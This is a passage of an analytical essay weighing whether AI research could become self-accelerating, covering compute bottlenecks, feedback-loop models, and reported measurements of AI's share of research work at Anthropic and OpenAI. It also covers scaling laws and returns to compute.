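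The note's best argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supposedly fixed supply of experiments grows along with the labour. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

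That reply weakens the strict version of the bottleneck argument, though total compute was still growing during those ten years. The rest of the case relies more on judgement. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and infers from this that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Since the estimate of ρ is based on that judgement about the maximum speed-up, the judgement can't also be evidence for the estimate.

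Forethought concludes that anywhere in this range the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour is enough to make progress at ρ = −0.2 only a third as fast as at ρ = 0. The note gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Fixed compute might also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements have worked mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and A, the level of the algorithms. If training compute stays at 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. However,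 researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs only because their compute kept growing. AIs doing research with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, economists working with the AI testing organisation METR, derive a condition that also applies while people still do much of it. They divide the feedback loop into links: better algorithms make a more capable model, a more capable model adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link's strength by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%.

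The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, which must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, and each 1% of effort eventually brings 1.5% more efficiency. The product is 0.9, so a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only 0.9%, and the acceleration does not sustain itself. One low elasticity can hold back the loop, and an elasticity of zero breaks it however high the others are. The elasticity of efficiency to research effort is the return to research, r. When AI does all the research and its labour grows in step with efficiency, the other two elasticities multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1 again.

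Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. On past data, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Research effort must then double for every doubling of efficiency, so a rise of 4.5 points has to double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

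Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points. They conclude that AI progress is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

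The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that they think is very likely too high. It also describes only the engineers' own work. Research depends on experiments too, so the gain for research as a whole should be smaller. Both reasons suggest that the true average is below 9%. However, an average over 16 points doesn't show how the gain changed from one point to the next. The latest point may have added much more than the first, and only the latest matters for whether progress is accelerating today.

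The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. Using that estimate in their formula gives an r of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But total research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

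Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds, and no laboratory publishes what share of its research budget it spends running AI. They ask companies to release both kinds of data. Until some do, the difference between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

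### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that is strong enough today may weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which could produce *growth spurts*, periods of acceleration that run out. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If the second process needed a tenth as much compute, the total would fall from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed none, the total would still be 50, so the gain can never exceed twofold. Some improvements are also limited in themselves. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting the program can only double its speed.

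METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from one run on one small problem, so they are weak evidence of how soon a larger research programme would stall.

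The acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities, because only those that help improve algorithms feed back into the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these *narrow capabilities* from the *broad capabilities* that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. AI might improve at an accelerating rate at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work that is hard to check or has little data. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

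A system that designs ever more efficient algorithms but has ordinary judgement about law, medicine or business would not be a superintelligence, even if r were well above 1. Its gains might still spread to other fields. For example, it might discover an algorithm that learns new subjects from very little data, and its successors could use it to catch up in those fields.

### More copies or more abilities?

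The basic equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead uses two quantities, *capability* (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and *efficiency* (how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks).

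An intelligence explosion on fixed compute requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, millions of AI copies quickly finish the tasks they can do, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the copies can take on more kinds of task, but there are no more of them, so fewer are available for each kind.

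Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, each with a threshold of 1. Efficiency at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45. Both central estimates exceed 1, but the return for efficiency could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52 and the return for capability from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Those ranges reflect how widely published estimates differ, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

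Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to run AI falls, since that determines the number of copies. Most existing estimates, including those behind the usual values of r, measure how fast the compute needed to train AI falls.

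The capability estimate starts from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli makes the strong assumption that the work of AI research has the same mix of task lengths as 96 of METR's test tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment may not get automated on that schedule, because its difficulty has little to do with how long it takes.

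The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the 49% figure doesn't account for the compute bottleneck. Nor does the model fully account for AI with better research judgement than the best people, which would push the figure the other way. It counts such judgement only as an efficiency gain on tasks AI can already do.

### Fast progress is not proof of a feedback loop

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses the mathematics of stability to derive a similar threshold. His *reproduction number* compares how much an improvement in AI adds to research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

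He counts only the part of each gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement is 4% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 5 divided by 4, or 1.25. If only 30% of the gain survives, the number is 0.75. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold of 1 without a more intelligent model, by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces.

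More staff or chips make progress faster, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change the reproduction number, because they equally speed up the accumulation of gains and the rate at which research gets harder. AI can improve very quickly while the number is below 1, and the number can cross 1 without any visible change at first. So how steeply test scores rise is not evidence of whether AI has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

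Yudkowsky had used the same kind of threshold in 2013, illustrating it with the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 more on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

In AI research, the delay is the time it takes to turn an improvement into a new model, and Burtsev shows that it limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the developer does in between. But training times could shrink. Forethought suggests that a developer with a 30-fold gain in efficiency could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. It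 expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined number is 1.1. Measurements from inside one company could then miss an acceleration across the field.

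Burtsev expects any such period to end when research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, unless a new method opens up more room for improvement. In his illustrative scenarios, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback that always stays below the threshold, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he considers. Nobody has yet measured how strong the feedback is, so he chose a strength for each scenario to show how differently the same equations can behave.

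## What have AI systems contributed to their successors so far?

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Some published results cover a single program that trains a small model, while others cover a whole laboratory's work over several months. The largest gains are on the narrowest tasks, but these gains are the weakest evidence that the next model will arrive sooner. Most figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are measuring their own systems.

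### Improving a program against a fixed score

An AI *agent* is a language model that runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. It needs *scaffolding*, the ordinary code around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. Some agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, can rewrite their own scaffolding. This is close to the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

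*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews many such systems and finds that most level off quickly. With Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. A model that misunderstood a problem will probably misjudge the correction too. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on external tests and on criteria that people designed. The tests provide judgement that the agent lacks, but the agent can improve only at what they measure.

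Zhang and colleagues say that almost all current systems improve themselves only in the weak sense, and that none in use has convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement. The distinction between the two isn't sharp, because an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at rewriting its own program.

A model can also write training data for its successor. This carries a risk known as *model collapse*, in which each generation trains on the last one's output and loses some variety. The risk is greatest when nobody filters the data. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful that AI could help design better practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

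The most striking result on a narrow task comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for every Claude model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

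A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2% of the speed it could have reached. A laboratory is unlikely to leave its main training code that slow, and Anthropic warns that the result is not a real-world training speed-up. The result is more reliable for comparing models with each other, since they all took the same test, than for comparing them with people, because a researcher given a month might also get well past 4-fold.

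Optimisation also suits AI unusually well, because the agent can time each version and keep the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but that the same models have low success rates on complex debugging. Anthropic describes one success at difficult debugging. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. This single case is poor evidence of how often Claude can solve such difficult bugs.

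### From one task to a whole project

AI agents have also chosen what to try in a research project. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

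If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long, but they cost only about $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That seriously limits its use on a successor. The agents could also see from their score after each experiment whether they were getting closer, but a researcher with a new idea for training models often can't know that until a large and expensive run has finished.

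Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It took 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

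But the test included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' choices beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were bad and the rest were strong, a model that beat 64% of the bad ones and 20% of the strong ones would make the better choice about 29% of the time. Such a model could help a researcher who suspects that something is wrong, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

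Evidence from outside the companies is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's four attempts at autonomous research in 2026, which revealed weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. The findings are compatible, because a highly rated idea can still fail when somebody tries it.

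### How much of a laboratory's work does AI do?

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Together, these figures mean that Claude writes at least 6.4 lines for every line an engineer merged in 2024. Most of Claude's code is therefore additional to what engineers produced before, so its contribution depends on how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

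Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so counting it as four years saved exaggerates its value.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure in their estimate of the feedback loop. They also report that technical workers surveyed by METR put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times.

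Readers have good reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

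Anthropic has since published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The share was 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. None of the work had reached AL5.

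According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude, whose work the index measures, then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than it was, because the index counts a task only once it reaches AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by August. If many tasks were already just short of AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them up to it at once. The word "leading" also overstates what AL4 means, since a person still decides that the task is worth doing and checks the result.

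OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks.

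These rates are far below what METR's time horizons suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and Mythos Preview one of at least 16, while OpenAI's agents succeed less than half the time at work that takes two to four hours. The comparison involves different models and different kinds of tasks. A test needs clear instructions and a definite way to score the answer, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge of the project.

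OpenAI's agents did much better at some kinds of work than others:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. A project needs several of these steps in a row. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, an agent would launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the result unaided only 16% of the time.

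Some of the improvement since March may come from researchers rather than agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, relays OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers learned to delegate more easy tasks, raising their share from 26% to 72%, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any change in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

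OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days in every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. But the researchers don't pay these prices themselves, and an agent working on a bad idea adds as much to these totals as one working on a good idea.

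The most informative answers come from a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A researcher willing to give up 40% of the staff expects the remaining 60%, with agents, to do at least as much as the full team without them. At the break-even point, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents, much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The question was hypothetical. Some researchers may also have assumed that they would still have older agents, in which case the gain over having no AI could be larger.

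### Who had the ideas?

These figures all measure the quantity of work. OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the main training attributed every central idea to people and said AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

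According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, for both models. Credit depends on memory and pride, and it may be hard to say who thought of what in a long conversation with an assistant. Even so, this is more direct evidence of what AI has contributed to a successor than any count of code. It suggests that AI's contribution to the ideas was small in September and had begun to grow by November.

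Several researchers said that agents still lack *research taste*, the ability to tell which problems and results matter, and that they produce poor work that needs careful checking before anyone builds on it. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than it seems. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This is a reasonable description of how the field has advanced. But Anthropic also says that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. If so, a laboratory that automates the routine work will run short of compute sooner.

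### Why a large share of the work can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days: 2 to choose an experiment, 8 to write code, 6 for a training run and 4 to check the results. If AI does 80% of the coding instantly, the coding falls to 1.6 days and the project to 13.6, so the project finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take 12 days.

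This is the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, and computer scientists call it *Amdahl's law*. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That part 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
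| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The table shows shares of working time before automation, which neither the proportion of code written by Claude nor the automation index measures. Claude could write 80% of the code at a laboratory where coding took up only a third of working time. The index can also understate AI's effect, because tasks at AL3 don't count toward the 26%, even if AI saves a researcher hours on them.

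Speeding up one step can even slow down another. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because engineers now produce so much more code. It has added an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human reviewers would have to catch the rest, or they would surface later. If checking the extra code in the example took one more day, the project would take 14.6 days and the speed-up would fall below 1.4.

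The researcher in the example can work on other projects during the training run, however. Each project used to take 14 days of the researcher's own time and now takes 7.6, so the researcher can finish 1.8 times as many projects in a year if the laboratory has enough chips to run them. Using agents encourages people to work this way, and at peak times two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. Parallel projects help when a laboratory has many independent ideas to test. They help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the researcher must then wait for each six-day run to finish.

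The part of the work that AI can't do may shrink over time. In the example, also automating the checking would cut the project from 13.6 days to 9.6. Those four days are more than half of what automating the code saved. Speed increases faster as fewer human tasks remain. If nine-tenths of the work is already instant, automating half of the rest doubles the speed again. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then large ones within a few months, unless compute for experiments becomes the new limit.

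### Has AI progress become faster?

If AI is speeding up research substantially, models should be improving faster than before. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to a larger effect. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating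 further. Anthropic redacted some of the material on that last point, so readers can't fully judge it.

METR's central estimate implies a smaller gain from AI than the doubling suggests. If the earlier pace was 1, the later pace was 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the difference, the pace without it would have been less than 1.5, so AI made progress at least a third faster. At the low end of the range, the same calculation gives a minimum gain of about 13%. The table shows roughly a one-third gain when AI makes a third of the work four times as fast. A fourfold gain in individual productivity is therefore compatible with a far smaller gain in the pace of progress.

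The number of agents supports the same conclusion. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. Working around the clock, they put in as many hours as about 130,000 full-time employees. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, and research were limited by hours of work, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. Either most of those hours are worth much less than a researcher's, or research is limited by something agents can't supply, such as good judgement or compute for experiments.

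More measurement may not settle the question soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities AI needs for this research are getting harder to measure. Models may also improve faster on the tests behind the Epoch index than at the unscored work that OpenAI's agents often fail to finish.

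Burtsev's model implies that the pace could also double without self-sustaining acceleration. Some of the increase may have come from hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Steady growth at that rate would sustain progress without accelerating it, but a company that began adding chips faster would speed up even if its agents contributed nothing. There is little public data on how much compute has gone into training models since 2024, so it is hard for outsiders to separate the effect of hardware from that of agents.

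## Does more compute make an AI more intelligent?

Besides running more copies of an AI, developers can spend extra compute on a larger training run, which has a large one-time cost, or on longer thinking, which raises the cost of every answer. The instability argument holds only if at least one of these last two uses keeps adding ability after an AI reaches human level.

### What a larger training run buys

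A language model first learns to predict the next token in a text. Its prediction error, the *loss*, is low if it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a *scaling law*:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and A is a constant. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The exponent α controls how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

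Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives an exponent (α) of 0.05 for compute. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and the remaining loss is 1, for a total of 2.5. Ten times the compute multiplies the remaining loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the total falls to 2.39. Halving the remaining loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

This return is better than it looks, because the loss is a poor guide to ability. In the example, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises only from 8.2% to 9.2%. Over a text of 100 tokens, these gains multiply, and the model becomes about 50,000 times as likely to produce exactly that text.

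The loss is also an average over every token, and predicting most tokens takes only a knowledge of spelling, grammar and common phrases. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. The loss falls by only 0.0023, less than a tenth of one percent of the total, even though the model has learned arithmetic. A small improvement on each step can also produce a large improvement on a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure ability separately from the loss.

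### Chips or better methods?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. For models from the same period and developer, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score from 20% to 36%, or from 50% to 69%, but from 90% to only 95%.

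Between the first and last periods of the study, the training compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as only a further 7.5-fold increase in compute. By the study's formula, the extra compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 19, while the shared improvements doubled them. The study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Methods mattered much more for small models. At the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold.

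Their data end in March 2025, when few models had learned to reason at length. A single test also has a maximum score, so it can't show much about the strongest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 38 tests on one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

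To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, one study compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by an average of 0.39 for each tenfold increase. That is 37% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so closing the whole gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much. But each family has only four models, and the estimate varies between families, from 190 times as much compute for the one with the steepest slope to 6,300 times for the one with the shallowest.

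Over a year, the best models gained about 0.55 on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added 0.30 with no increase in compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which adds another 0.23 at the average slope. On these figures, compute accounts for a little under half of the progress, a much smaller share than Mertens and colleagues found.

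The two results differ partly because nobody has a good estimate of how fast methods improve. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold, and suggests that much of the gain comes from better data.

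Some of the gain from better methods also depends on buying more chips. Earlier research estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested the main innovations in small training runs and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after allowing for innovations it hadn't tested. Much of the rest appeared only in larger runs. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

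A developer who buys 30 times as many chips may therefore also get a fourfold gain in efficiency from a method it already has. This favours the instability argument, because effective compute would grow by more than the number of chips. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the 22,000-fold figure is for runs about 100,000 times larger.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the best score attainable with a given amount of training compute hardly changed over those years. On mathematical reasoning, newer models kept beating the scores earlier models had reached with the same compute. Mathematics is also where developers can most easily check a model's answers, which becomes important once they train models to reason.

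### How much is that on a human scale?

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective compute moves an AI up by about one standard deviation of human ability, or 15 IQ points. Its main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. GPT-4 scored about half a standard deviation higher on the SAT, a test for university applicants, and about 1.4 standard deviations higher on the verbal part of a test for postgraduate applicants.

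*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (Dearnaley, 2026) estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. The estimate is based on comparing human tests with AI benchmarks. A person's chance of answering a test question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, while AI systems take about a tenfold increase in effective compute to go from 10% to 90% on a typical benchmark.

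Going from an IQ of 100 to the 140 that Hall gave for a research scientist would take 460 times as much effective compute at Redwood's rate, but only about six times as much at Dearnaley's. AI systems have gained 15 to 20 IQ points a year on one set of unpublished questions while effective compute grew about tenfold a year, which fits Redwood's rate. Dearnaley considers this measured gain an underestimate because AI abilities are so uneven that a few weak areas hold down the total score.

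A reader commenting on the essay objected that the shape of these curves comes from the people who write the tests. They choose questions that current models can't yet answer and spread out the difficulty so that the test stays useful for a while. This objection seriously weakens the figure of 50, since a benchmark with a wider range of questions would give a lower number. It matters less for the broader claim that each tenfold increase adds a similar amount, which Ho and colleagues found after combining many tests.

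Dearnaley calculates that going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in compute, at 50 points each. Better chips may provide about five more before they reach a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms perhaps another five. Even so, Dearnaley suggests an IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, and argues that a 100-point lead is enough to win almost any contest that depends on intelligence. These numbers are far outside the range in which the IQ scale has been tested on people, so they are more useful as illustrations of the argument than as predictions.

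Whether the returns look small also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues found that a gain of 0.39 on their scale goes with a time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can do, about 4.2 times as long. The same tenfold increase in compute therefore adds a fixed number of points on their scale but multiplies the time horizon. The time horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6, so a hundredfold increase in compute extends it from one hour to more than 17. Whether exponential growth in compute brings linear or exponential growth in capability, a question Genewein and colleagues left open, therefore depends on how capability is measured.

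### Letting a model think for longer

A model that reasons before it answers can break a problem into steps, find mistakes and try again. The first few thousand tokens of reasoning often help a great deal. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With 500 tokens to think, they solved 28% and 25% of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then began to fall.

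Larger models working as agents can use more tokens before they stop improving. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, showed no statistically reliable gain on search tasks beyond 112,000 tokens.

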